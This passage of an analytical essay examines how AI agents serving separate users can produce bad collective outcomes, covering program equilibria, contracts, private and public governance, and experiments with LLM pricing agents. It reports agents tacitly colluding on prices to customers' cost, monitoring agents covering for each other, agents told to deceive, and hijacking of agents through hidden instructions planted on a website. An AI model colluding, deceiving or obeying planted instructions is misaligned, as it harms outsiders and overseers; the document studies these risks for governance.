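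Programs can also simulate each other, with a small chance of skipping the simulation so that the process eventually ends. This becomes unwieldy in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average. With ten, it would start almost nine.

A language model is harder to read than any of these programs, because its dispositions are spread over billions of numbers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore had models write short programs to play for them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the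 strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models may well do better. But a partner that always cooperates is an easy case, and a program that cooperates with it might still exploit other partners.

Reading code is useful only if it is the code that runs. Someone has to guarantee this, and some private protocols for agents are meant to carry such commitments.

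### Contracts that transfer payoffs

Agents could also agree to pay one another. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that transfer rewards between agents depending on what they do. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. The paper then adds a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If the other player cooperates, a player now loses 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player loses 2 by defecting and only 1.5 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other player does, and both players have reason to sign.

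Christoffersen and colleagues proved that this works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. If a sufficiently wide range of contracts is available, every equilibrium in which agents act sensibly at each stage gives the group the highest possible total. The proof has demanding conditions:

- Every agent has full information about the situation, and payments can depend on anything the agents do.
- Only one agent may propose a contract. If several can, the result may fall short of the best total.
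- Any agent can veto the contract, and a single veto cancels it for everybody.
- Nobody can break the contract, because it changes the agents' rewards directly.

On the database, a contract could make each heavy user pay 6 to the other nine. Heavy use would then leave its user 0.5 worse off, so all ten would hold back and the total would rise from 65 to 100. The proof also implies that the proposer can take all of the extra 35 by charging a fee for the agreement. The others will pay up to 3.5 each, since they would get only 6.5 without a contract, which leaves the proposer with 41.5 and everyone else with 6.5. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and suggest limiting transfers, though that might lower the total.

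The theorem depends heavily on its assumed veto rule, under which one user's refusal to sign returns everyone to heavy use, so refusing gains him nothing. In practice, the other nine might go ahead without him, since they would still be better off than under universal heavy use. If he expects them to do so, he will refuse and get 15.5.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, agents earned rewards by eating apples, which grew only if somebody cleaned a nearby river, and cleaning earned nothing. Under the contract, agents earned a payment for each piece of waste they removed. In another game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through. Agents that trained with contracts did much better in both games than agents that pursued only their own rewards. In the more complex games, ordinary training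 often failed to find good contracts, so the researchers first had the agents practise under random ones. The resulting agents usually did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group. But the researchers designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, and real contracts also need somebody to enforce payment.

### Would users keep a cooperative agent?

Users can choose their agents, and a database user still gains 5.5 by replacing a considerate agent with a selfish one. Users of selfish agents also always look more successful, because they get 6.5 more than users of considerate agents on the same service. If people copy whoever is doing best, considerate agents will disappear.

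This objection is much weaker against conditional programs and contracts, because they change what a user gains by breaking ranks.

| How the other nine are held to restraint | Tenth user holds back | Tenth user breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Their agents give weight to other users | 10 | 15.5 |
| Their programs hold back only if all ten match | 10 | 6.5 |
| All ten have signed a contract charging 6 for heavy use | 10 | 9.5 |

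Duclaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. They varied how much programs could learn about each other and simulated a population in which successful programs spread. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation survived.

But if the program demands ten matching copies, one user who refuses to run it brings everyone down to 6.5, and among a million users someone will always refuse. A more tolerant program could hold back as long as at least seven copies are running. The first three users to leave would then each gain 5.5 by free riding on the remaining copies, which would continue to hold back. The other seven would stay, because the next to leave would trigger heavy use and drop from 7 to 6.5.

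Some people expect competition to favour cooperative agents because users and firms will avoid the others, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, as well as reputations and punishment. AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and an operator can retrain an agent with a bad reputation or relaunch it under another name. The same objection applies to conditional programs, which don't help an agent that can't tell what it is dealing with.

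### Could a few developers set one policy?

A small number of developers supply the models behind most AI agents. If they all built in the same restraint, users could not switch to a selfish agent, and the selection problem would largely disappear.

A developer acting alone would need a very large share of the market for restraint to benefit its own customers. Suppose it supplies *m* of the ten agents and makes them all hold back, while the others continue their heavy use. Each of its customers then gets *m* units, compared with 6.5 if everyone is a heavy user, so they benefit only if the developer supplies at least seven agents. Even then, any one customer could gain 5.5 units by leaving, and if the developer were left with fewer than seven agents, its remaining customers would be worse off than if everyone were a heavy user.

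Several developers could adopt the policy together more easily than a million users could, because there are few of them, they compete for years and they can test each other's products. But the first to relax its policy would attract customers from the rest, so the developers would face the collective action problem that the users had faced. A law could hold them all to the same policy.

Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and its developer can't take it back. In the database example, the policy could still work if a few users did this. If three of the ten users ran modified models, the other seven would still get 7 each, slightly more than if everyone used the database heavily. If four did, the other six would get 6 each.

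Firms that deploy agents can readily change the agents' behaviour through instructions, without retraining them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told one open-weight model, Kimi K2, either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where that helped. The agents told to use deception tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not substantially outscore them. They were also the only agents to use feints.

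Developers can make agents follow some policies even when users tell them not to. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) reports that models now reject more than 97 per cent of harmful requests, whereas the first language models rejected almost none. Overuse is harder to recognise than a request for help with a weapon, because each query is harmless on its own and the damage depends on what everyone else is doing. A uniform policy in commercial agents could cover many ordinary users, but it would probably miss those with the most to gain from evading it.

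Building cooperation into agents would also give a few companies a great deal of power over how people's agents treat others. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to be cooperative but oppose a single "moral chokepoint". They favour many legitimate centres of oversight and want users and communities to choose much of what their systems aim for. But giving users more choice means a developer can promise less about how those users' agents will treat other people.

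### Which cooperation should agents engage in?

Each of these mechanisms would also help the two petrol stations collude. Their agents could run matching programs that keep the price high, or sign a contract that makes whoever undercuts the other pay. The theorem about contracts guarantees the highest total payoff for the parties to the game. If the drivers aren't among them, that total is the stations' combined profit, which is what a perfect cartel would maximize.

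Sellers can use commitments to keep prices high without AI. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of clauses that promise to match a competitor's price. These clauses can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, even though they sound good for customers. The reason is that a price cut no longer wins customers from competitors who match it.

Dafoe and colleagues warned from the start that cooperative skills can help people collude or exclude others, and that the ability to make credible promises is also the ability to make credible threats. The three privileged users of the database, whose position depends on the threat of punishment, show how close promises and threats can be. Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on the whole. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those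 who cooperate, that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, and that large cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones.

This may be right on average, but it doesn't help the drivers, because the sellers gain at their expense. Giving the drivers capable agents of their own would help them find the cheaper station, but not if both stations charge the same high price.

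Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much agents can learn about one another. They worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work might cover for each other instead, so in their experiments they treat cooperation as the outcome to prevent. Less transparency would help there and with the petrol stations, but it would make restraint harder with the database. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants training to encourage cooperation and reduce collusion, which requires somebody to decide what counts as each. Simply telling agents not to collude may also be too weak, as it was in the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

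### Agents that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse unlawful acts even when their principals order them. They fear "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law for their principals. A law-following agent would still work for its user, but only within limits that a legislature or court had set for everyone. Its developer wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give strangers' interests, or whether two sellers may coordinate their prices.

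A law-following agent can only be as considerate as the law requires. If no law limits heavy use of the database, ten such agents will all use it heavily, and each user will get 6.5. If a law caps the number of queries, all ten will stay under the cap, even where nobody would catch a violation. These agents would not need the fine of 55 that was necessary when only one violation in ten led to a penalty. They would still have to interpret the law, for instance by deciding whether a user may run five agents that each stay just below the cap.

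Selection is a problem here too. Under a weakly enforced cap, a user could gain 5.5 by replacing his law-following agent with a henchman, so the state would have to make henchmen hard to obtain or costly to use. This would still require public enforcement, in addition to writing a suitable law.

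## The case for private rules

Companies already write many of the rules that AI agents must follow. A website can block an agent, a payment firm can cap an agent's spending, and the owner of a database can charge for every query. Some people expect rules like these to provide most of the coordination agents need, and would leave to the state only what companies can't or won't do.

### What firms have reason to build

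In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues that private firms will build most "agent infrastructure" because it makes their products more valuable. The term refers to the shared systems and protocols that agents need to work usefully and safely. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives this infrastructure three functions: tracing actions to particular agents and users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

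Firms have a strong incentive to build tools that help users control their agents. People are more likely to trust an agent with money if they can limit its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes. But a firm's interests can still differ from its customers', and it might set the default spending limit too high or make the undo function hard to find. Chan compares this with credit cards, where regulation made it easier to dispute fraudulent charges.

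Firms also gain from helping agents deal with websites and with each other. A shopping site benefits from agents that buy things but not from agents that post spam, so its owner has reason to admit some and block others. Chan expects companies that sell bot protection to adapt their products to agents, perhaps by feeding irrelevant content to unwelcome ones. Agents that trade with one another need a common language, reputations, and ways to make their promises believable, such as deposits they lose if they don't deliver. Existing internet standards bodies could agree on the shared standards.

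Developers have only a weak incentive to address systemic risks. If several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by planting a hidden instruction on one supplier's website. Firms would have to pool data about their agents' behavior to detect the attack, and they might need a way to halt agents in an emergency to contain it. But customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the whole system. Chan notes that fear for the industry's reputation gives developers some reason to act, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged for them to share information.

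In the database example, these incentives depend on ownership. A developer gains nothing by sparing the other nine users, but the database's owner gains by preventing the slowdown, because a slow service loses customers. The petrol station owners would gain from building the wrong tools, ones that help their agents keep the price high.

Privately built infrastructure can also work badly. Customers often overlook security, although private firms championed the encryption of websites. A platform with its own agents could give them faster access than it gives a rival's. An agent might be unable to move its reputation between platforms, just as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp. Chan had no evidence that firms were yet favouring certain agents or locking users in, but he thinks they may have reasons to.

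Chan thinks significant government intervention isn't yet warranted. He sees only one gap that governments clearly need to fill. If agents are to present official identity documents, governments must let others check that the documents are genuine. Otherwise he wants governments to monitor agents. Consumer agencies could test new ones, cybersecurity agencies could look for weaknesses, and statistical agencies could track adoption. If private infrastructure turned out to be failing, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up their own institutions. He adds that governments may lack the technical skill to do better, and that users may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance.

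Waiting for evidence is sensible where failures are small and easy to see, but Chan's own examples from finance show the danger of waiting when they are large or hard to see. The US created a council to watch for risks across its financial system only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised its trading halts only after the 1987 crash.

### Shared protocols and designed markets

Two protocols have become important for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a standard way to use outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange messages. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. It oversees MCP through its Agentic AI Foundation. Companies are more comfortable adopting a standard that no competitor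 controls.

Common protocols can prevent miscoordination, but heavy use of the database would still gain each user 5.5, however many messages the ten agents exchanged. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such protocols necessary but not sufficient, and says that large agent markets will also need reliable authentication and billing. Of these, billing would help the database, because it lets the owner charge for queries.

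Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how to design whole markets for agents. They classify agent economies by whether they are planned or emerge on their own, and by whether they are sealed or "permeable", meaning that their troubles can spread to the human economy. If current trends continue, they expect a vast, permeable economy that nobody planned. They would like agent economies to be more separate from the human one, but this depends on the choices of many firms and users, so achieving it is itself a collective action problem.

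One proposed design, which draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is an auction with equal budgets. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and agents bid with it for shared resources such as computing power or priority access. A user with an urgent task can spend heavily now, while one who can wait can save for later. By Dworkin's test, the result is fair if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

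Agents could bid for permits to query the database heavily. Equal budgets would stop the richest user from buying all the permits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would be left out. The owner would also still have to decide how many permits to issue, and issuing ten would put every user back at 6.5.

### Who can be shut out

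Private rules depend largely on exclusion. The owner of the database may be unable to collect a fine, but he can refuse service. Suppose he catches one violation in ten and bars the offender for *n* rounds. The user loses 10 for each round he misses, so the ban takes 10*n* from him, and the expected loss from a violation is *n*. A ban of six rounds is therefore enough to outweigh the gain of 5.5. At the same detection rate, a fine would have to exceed 55.

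A ban achieves nothing if the user can immediately return under another name. Tomašev and colleagues discuss preventing this by requiring proof that a unique human stands behind each account, for example through an iris scan. They also suggest giving agents reputations in the form of signed digital certificates. A marketplace could certify that a selling agent has completed its past sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature, though it should believe the certificate only if it trusts the marketplace. Reputations give an agent something to lose only after it has built up a long record.

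Whoever controls access to something can exclude the people who need it. A marketplace can bar a seller, and the database owner can bar a user. The body that maintains an open protocol has much less power to exclude, because anyone can write software that follows a published standard. Exclusion also fails when people can do harm without asking for access. The two petrol stations sell directly to drivers, so their pricing agents can keep the price high without anyone's permission.

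Nobody can easily exclude the gatekeeper either. If the database owner earned more from heavy use than he lost through the slowdown, he would have no reason to prevent it. Tomašev and colleagues think that markets for agents will need legislation as well as technology, so that regulators can penalise offenders and revoke their credentials. The law might even forbid transactions with unregistered agents. An offender would then lose access to the whole network, whereas a private ban covers only one platform.

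### Could agents bargain the problem away?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle externalities privately if bargaining cost nothing. A factory could pay its neighbour to accept its smoke, or the neighbour could pay the factory to stop. In practice, people have to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the deal. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) argues that AI agents will cut the cost of doing this so far that people can settle many externalities themselves. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also predicts that agents will dramatically reduce the cost of transactions in digital markets.

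In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma. The family's agent sets a price for diesel trucks to enter their street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to let her through.

The database example shows why this is attractive. Suppose every user has a right to fast service, so a heavy user must first buy the consent of the other nine. Each of them loses 1, so together they would want at least 9. Only the hospital, which gains 12, gains enough to pay that. A charge of 9 would produce the same outcome, but here no authority has to estimate the harm, and the money goes to the people who bear it.

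When the hospital has to buy nine people's consent, any of them can also hold out for more. If each asks for 1.5, the total is 13.5 and the hospital gives up, although the others would lose only 9 from its heavy use. Krier suggests that people in this position form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these into a single offer. Krier argues that because all members receive a common price, exaggerating won't increase anyone's payment and may prevent a deal.

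That is too optimistic if every member has to agree. The common price must satisfy the most demanding member, who can raise it by exaggerating. If his true figure is 1 and he enters 1.3, all nine get 1.3, and the hospital still accepts because it pays 11.7. If he overestimates what the hospital will pay and enters 1.4, the total is 12.6 and the deal collapses. Nobody else knows his true figure, and faster negotiation doesn't reveal it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even with one buyer and one seller, when neither knows the other's limit, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens.

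Krier proposes stronger remedies for hold-outs. People who name extreme prices would pay a tax on the value they claim, and a group that blocked a project would have to compensate those who lost out as a result. These remedies could work, but only on people who can't opt out, and a voluntary club can't tax somebody who declines to join.

Lower transaction costs can also create externalities, as when assistants reserve every table in town. A commenter on Krier's essay similarly objected that AI makes it trivial to send tailored job applications in bulk, which makes it harder to match people with jobs.

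Under Krier's proposal, the state would still enforce the agents' contracts, because a trucking company might refuse to pay what its agent had promised. It would also prohibit catastrophic acts such as releasing a pathogen, which no price can make acceptable. And since people need to have rights before they can bargain over them, Krier wants democratic politics to decide who gets which rights at the start.

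That last choice determines how heavily the database is used by default. If users have a right to fast service, nobody uses it heavily unless the hospital pays to change that. If everyone instead has a right to unlimited queries, all ten use it heavily unless they persuade each other to stop.

### A voluntary pact among the ten

Suppose the users do start with that freedom. Their agents can find each other, draft a pact and enforce it on its members at no cost, but nobody has to join. Outsiders continue their heavy use. The members limit their use if this makes them better off than having no pact, and otherwise they dissolve it.

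| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 15.5 |

In a pact of six, each member would get 6, less than the 6.5 each gets without a pact, so the pact would dissolve. With seven members, each would get 7, and none would want to leave, because the other six would then abandon the pact and the one who left would drop to 6.5. With eight members, each would get 8, but any one of them could get 13.5 by leaving, since the other seven would still find the pact worthwhile. The pact is therefore stable at seven members, the same threshold at which a tolerant version of the matching programs would hold.

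The pact raises the total for all ten users to 89.5, compared with 65 under universal heavy use and 100 under universal restraint. But the three outsiders get nearly twice as much as the members who make their gains possible. Every user would prefer to be one of the three, and if four insist on staying out, there is no pact.

Easy bargaining doesn't remove this free-riding, because each user decides whether to join before there is a pact to bargain over. The seven members could pay the outsiders to hold back too. Each outsider would need 3.5 on top of the 10 he would get under full restraint, a total of 10.5 for the three of them. Each member would contribute 1.5 and keep 8.5, which is better than 7, and the total for all ten users would reach 100. But users who expected such an offer would have good reason to refuse to join at first, because refusing would guarantee them 13.5 and joining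 would bring only 8.5.

Larger groups do much worse. Consider a group of a hundred in which each heavy user still lowers everyone's payoff by 1 unit, and the service is valuable enough that they all keep using it. The stable pact still has only seven members, because each gives up 6.5 by holding back and gains 1 for every member who does so, including himself. The pact recovers only 7 per cent of what universal restraint would gain, compared with 70 per cent in a group of ten.

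Krier writes that the agents of 10,000 residents could solve the collective action problem by forming a coalition in a nanosecond and setting a price for a factory's extra pollution. The coalition works because the law has already given the residents a right they can sell. The factory has to pay them, so anyone who stays out of the coalition can miss out on the money. If the residents had to pay the factory to stop polluting, those who contributed nothing would breathe the same clean air as everyone else.

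### Communities that govern themselves

People often manage shared resources better than this arithmetic suggests. Elinor Ostrom studied communities of 50 to 15,000 people that had done so for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and in 1990 she set out eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet.

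| Ostrom's condition | Do agents from many owners meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Where an owner controls access, but rarely on the open internet |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | They could, since software can adjust a limit every minute |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Rarely, because platforms usually write the terms |
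| Monitors are users or answer to them | Counting is cheap, but the platform often holds the records |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Only if an offender can't change its name |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | On some platforms, but seldom across several |
| The government lets the group make its own rules | Often, though competition law may stop rivals from agreeing on limits |
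| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Partly, through protocols, platforms and national law |

Software makes some of these conditions easier to meet than they were in Törbel, where somebody had to count the cows. But the villagers knew who belonged to the village, expected to live there for decades and could help change its rules. Ten research groups that share a database could have much the same advantages, but a million people whose agents use a public website for a few seconds have almost none.

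Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents help people at a gathering to arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. A group like that has a clear membership, and its members will meet again, so success there would be weak evidence that agents could do the same for strangers.

### Private regulators with a public licence

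Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a mixture of public and private rules in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government holds them to account for the results. Hadfield and Clark proposed this because self-regulation leaves power with companies that have a conflict of interest and are racing one another.

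The government might set a limit on how much the database may slow down. One licensed regulator could then cap its clients' queries, another could charge for them, and a third could test agents before their users deployed them. The government wouldn't need to know which method worked best.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers, cites precedents for private rules in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. American railway companies agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signals. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission but let stock exchanges regulate themselves under its supervision. The railways' problem was mostly miscoordination, since all the companies benefited when their trains could use the same tracks. Stock exchanges, where the state kept a supervisor, had a different problem because a trader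 can profit by breaking the rules.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* lists this race to the bottom among the main challenges. In the database case, a regulator that allowed heavy use could offer each client an extra 5.5. If one user switched to it, the others would have the same reason to follow, and competition between regulators would recreate the problem they were meant to solve.

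In principle the government prevents this by checking outcomes and withdrawing licences. That works best when it can trace a bad outcome to one regulator's clients, as it might with a faulty product. But the database slowdown depends on all ten users, and if three regulators divided those users among them, each could blame the others' clients. Putting all ten under one regulator would make it clear who was responsible but would end the competition. For collective failures, the government would probably have to set at least a minimum rule, such as a cap for each user, and let regulators compete over how to enforce it.

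AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests making AI developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it has a reason to be strict that a hired certifier lacks. Like liability, this would help with large, traceable harms but do little for the database.

### What California enacted

California considered a version of this idea in Senate Bill 813, which Fathom sponsored. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed from version to version. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

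By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter ones for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature later dropped the commission too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must also develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, taking account of conflicts of interest and misleading reports. The law's other main provisions are limited:

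- No company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.
- A company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, but the audit doesn't decide the case.
- Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding.

CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

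The result is far from a regulatory market. The state sets no safety outcome, companies don't have to buy oversight, and certification no longer brings a presumption of reasonable care. Without that presumption, a company has less to gain from finding a lenient verifier, but it also has less reason to hire any verifier. Companies that do want an audit still have reason to shop around, because a favourable one may impress customers and carry some weight in court. The rule on payment prevents a company from buying a particular verdict, but a verifier may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

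Verifiers can depend on companies in other ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few independent bodies could afford such work without help from the company concerned, though the free access doesn't show that METR softened its findings. The Assembly committee also quotes a letter from industry associations that describes the supply of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

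Other American proposals would make audits compulsory. According to the committee, the Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A draft federal bill would have them hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Compulsory audits would give verifiers steady work, but they would also make lenient verifiers more valuable to companies, which could no longer avoid being audited.

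California's law defines verifiers by their ability to assess the risks of "an AI system or model". A verifier who examined the ten database agents one at a time would see that each served its user well. To find the slowdown, the verifier would have to study all ten together, and no single user or developer has much reason to pay for that.

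## Whether well-behaved agents do produce bad collective results

The example of the ten database users shows that agents can serve their principals perfectly and still produce a bad collective result, but its payoffs are invented. How much anyone should do about such failures depends on how often they happen with real agents. Chan, for example, would have governments wait for evidence before they intervene. Theory and experiments with language models now provide a fair amount of evidence, and real markets provide a little.

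### Serving each principal and serving the group

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which several principals each hand all their decisions to their own agent. It uses four measures, each running from 0 to 1, to separate how well each agent serves its principal from how well the agents do as a group.

| Measure | What it captures | Value for the ten database agents |
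|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best possible result, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the whole group | About 0.02 |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total the agents close | 0 |

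Collective alignment is almost zero on the database because what each agent wants most, heavy use for its own user, lowers the group's total.

Even when each agent serves its own principal well, the group can do badly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent scores 1 on both individual measures, a game's only Nash equilibrium can leave the principals with a loss almost as large as the difference between the best and worst results they could imagine. Two agents with the following payoffs come close to a loss that large.

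| | Other agent holds back | Other agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | 100 | 0 |
| **Agent doesn't** | 101 | 1 |

Each agent gets its principal 1 more by not holding back, whatever the other does, so each principal ends up with 1 instead of the 100 it would have had if both agents had held back. The loss of 99 is 98 per cent of the range of possible payoffs, from 0 to 101. Losses this large can also occur when goals are similar. In another family of games, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of possible actions grows, but the loss still approaches the whole range.

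Sourbut and colleagues also put an upper limit on the principals' losses. Apart from a correction for differences in how the agents' and principals' payoffs are scaled, the limit has three parts: losses from agents having the wrong goals, from their individual mistakes, and from their failure to cooperate. In the database example, the first two are zero and the third is 3.5 per user, which is the whole difference between 10 and 6.5. In other games, even slight departures from best play can take the group from its ideal result to almost its worst.

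The measures add up principals' payoffs, so an improvement for the group may still leave somebody worse off. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, which the car values at 6, or a coast road, which it values at 2. If both choose the motorway, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3. Even if the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do, both cars take the motorway, and the passengers get 3 each. Sending one car along the coast would raise the total from 6 to 8, but the passenger in that car would get only 2.

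Collective capability counts only the agents' principals, so two petrol stations' agents that kept the price high would score well on it. Experiments with pricing agents therefore test for harm to people who aren't principals, while experiments with shared resources test whether agents harm their own principals.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The first influential experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns and increasingly favours the best. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that two such programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating (recounted in Lee 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as sellers in a cartel would. Other researchers have since argued that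 some programs of this kind settle on high prices only because they stop trying other actions too soon, not as a strategy. Q-learning programs also need long training, which makes them awkward for a real shop to use.

Language models need no such training. In a study first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand, and the agents couldn't exchange messages. The researchers ran 21 simulations with each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agents to maximise long-run profit but didn't tell them to collude or retaliate. In the first, they also warned against undermining profitability.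 In the second, they encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. They were higher under the first, where some exceeded the price a monopolist would choose. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war, so the researchers tested whether this affected prices. When they reset finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a concern about price wars, and ran the simulations again, the agent charged more.

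The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Garra repeated the experiment with a newer and cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29 per cent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level.

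Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. Lin and colleagues gave two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two products to sell, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, again without the two communicating. Some specialisation saves money because the cheaper producer makes more of each product. But once a firm withdraws completely, its rival has no competitor to keep the price down.

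The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 study, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This fits the experiments well, because high prices that depend on programs responding to each other require two programs. However, the software was an older kind than language-model agents, and we can't tell from margins alone how it raised prices. Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay, who found that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, everyone's prices rise. Drivers pay more whether the cause is collusion or a difference in speed, but a remedy for collusion might not work on a difference in speed.

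### How easily the high prices break down

Most of these experiments used identical agents, which may make it easier to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the agents differ.

They began with a model of two sellers who rely on the same kind of threat as the database users in the repeated game. If either seller undercuts the high price, both charge the competitive price from then on. The threat works only if each seller gives the next round enough weight. For the database users, the minimum was 61 per cent.

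The threat is weaker if a rival might not notice the undercutting. If the rival detects it with probability *ρ*, the required weight with the database payoffs becomes 5.5/(5.5 + 3.5*ρ*). This rises from 61 per cent when detection is certain to 76 per cent when the chance is one in two, and 94 per cent when it is one in ten. One impatient seller, or one who can't see the other's prices, should therefore make a high price harder to maintain.

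Keppo and colleagues then ran the market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public. They told a patient agent to value each future round at 95 per cent of the one before it, and a short-sighted agent to ignore the future. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. With two sellers and a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

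| Agents | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| One that sees the rival's prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
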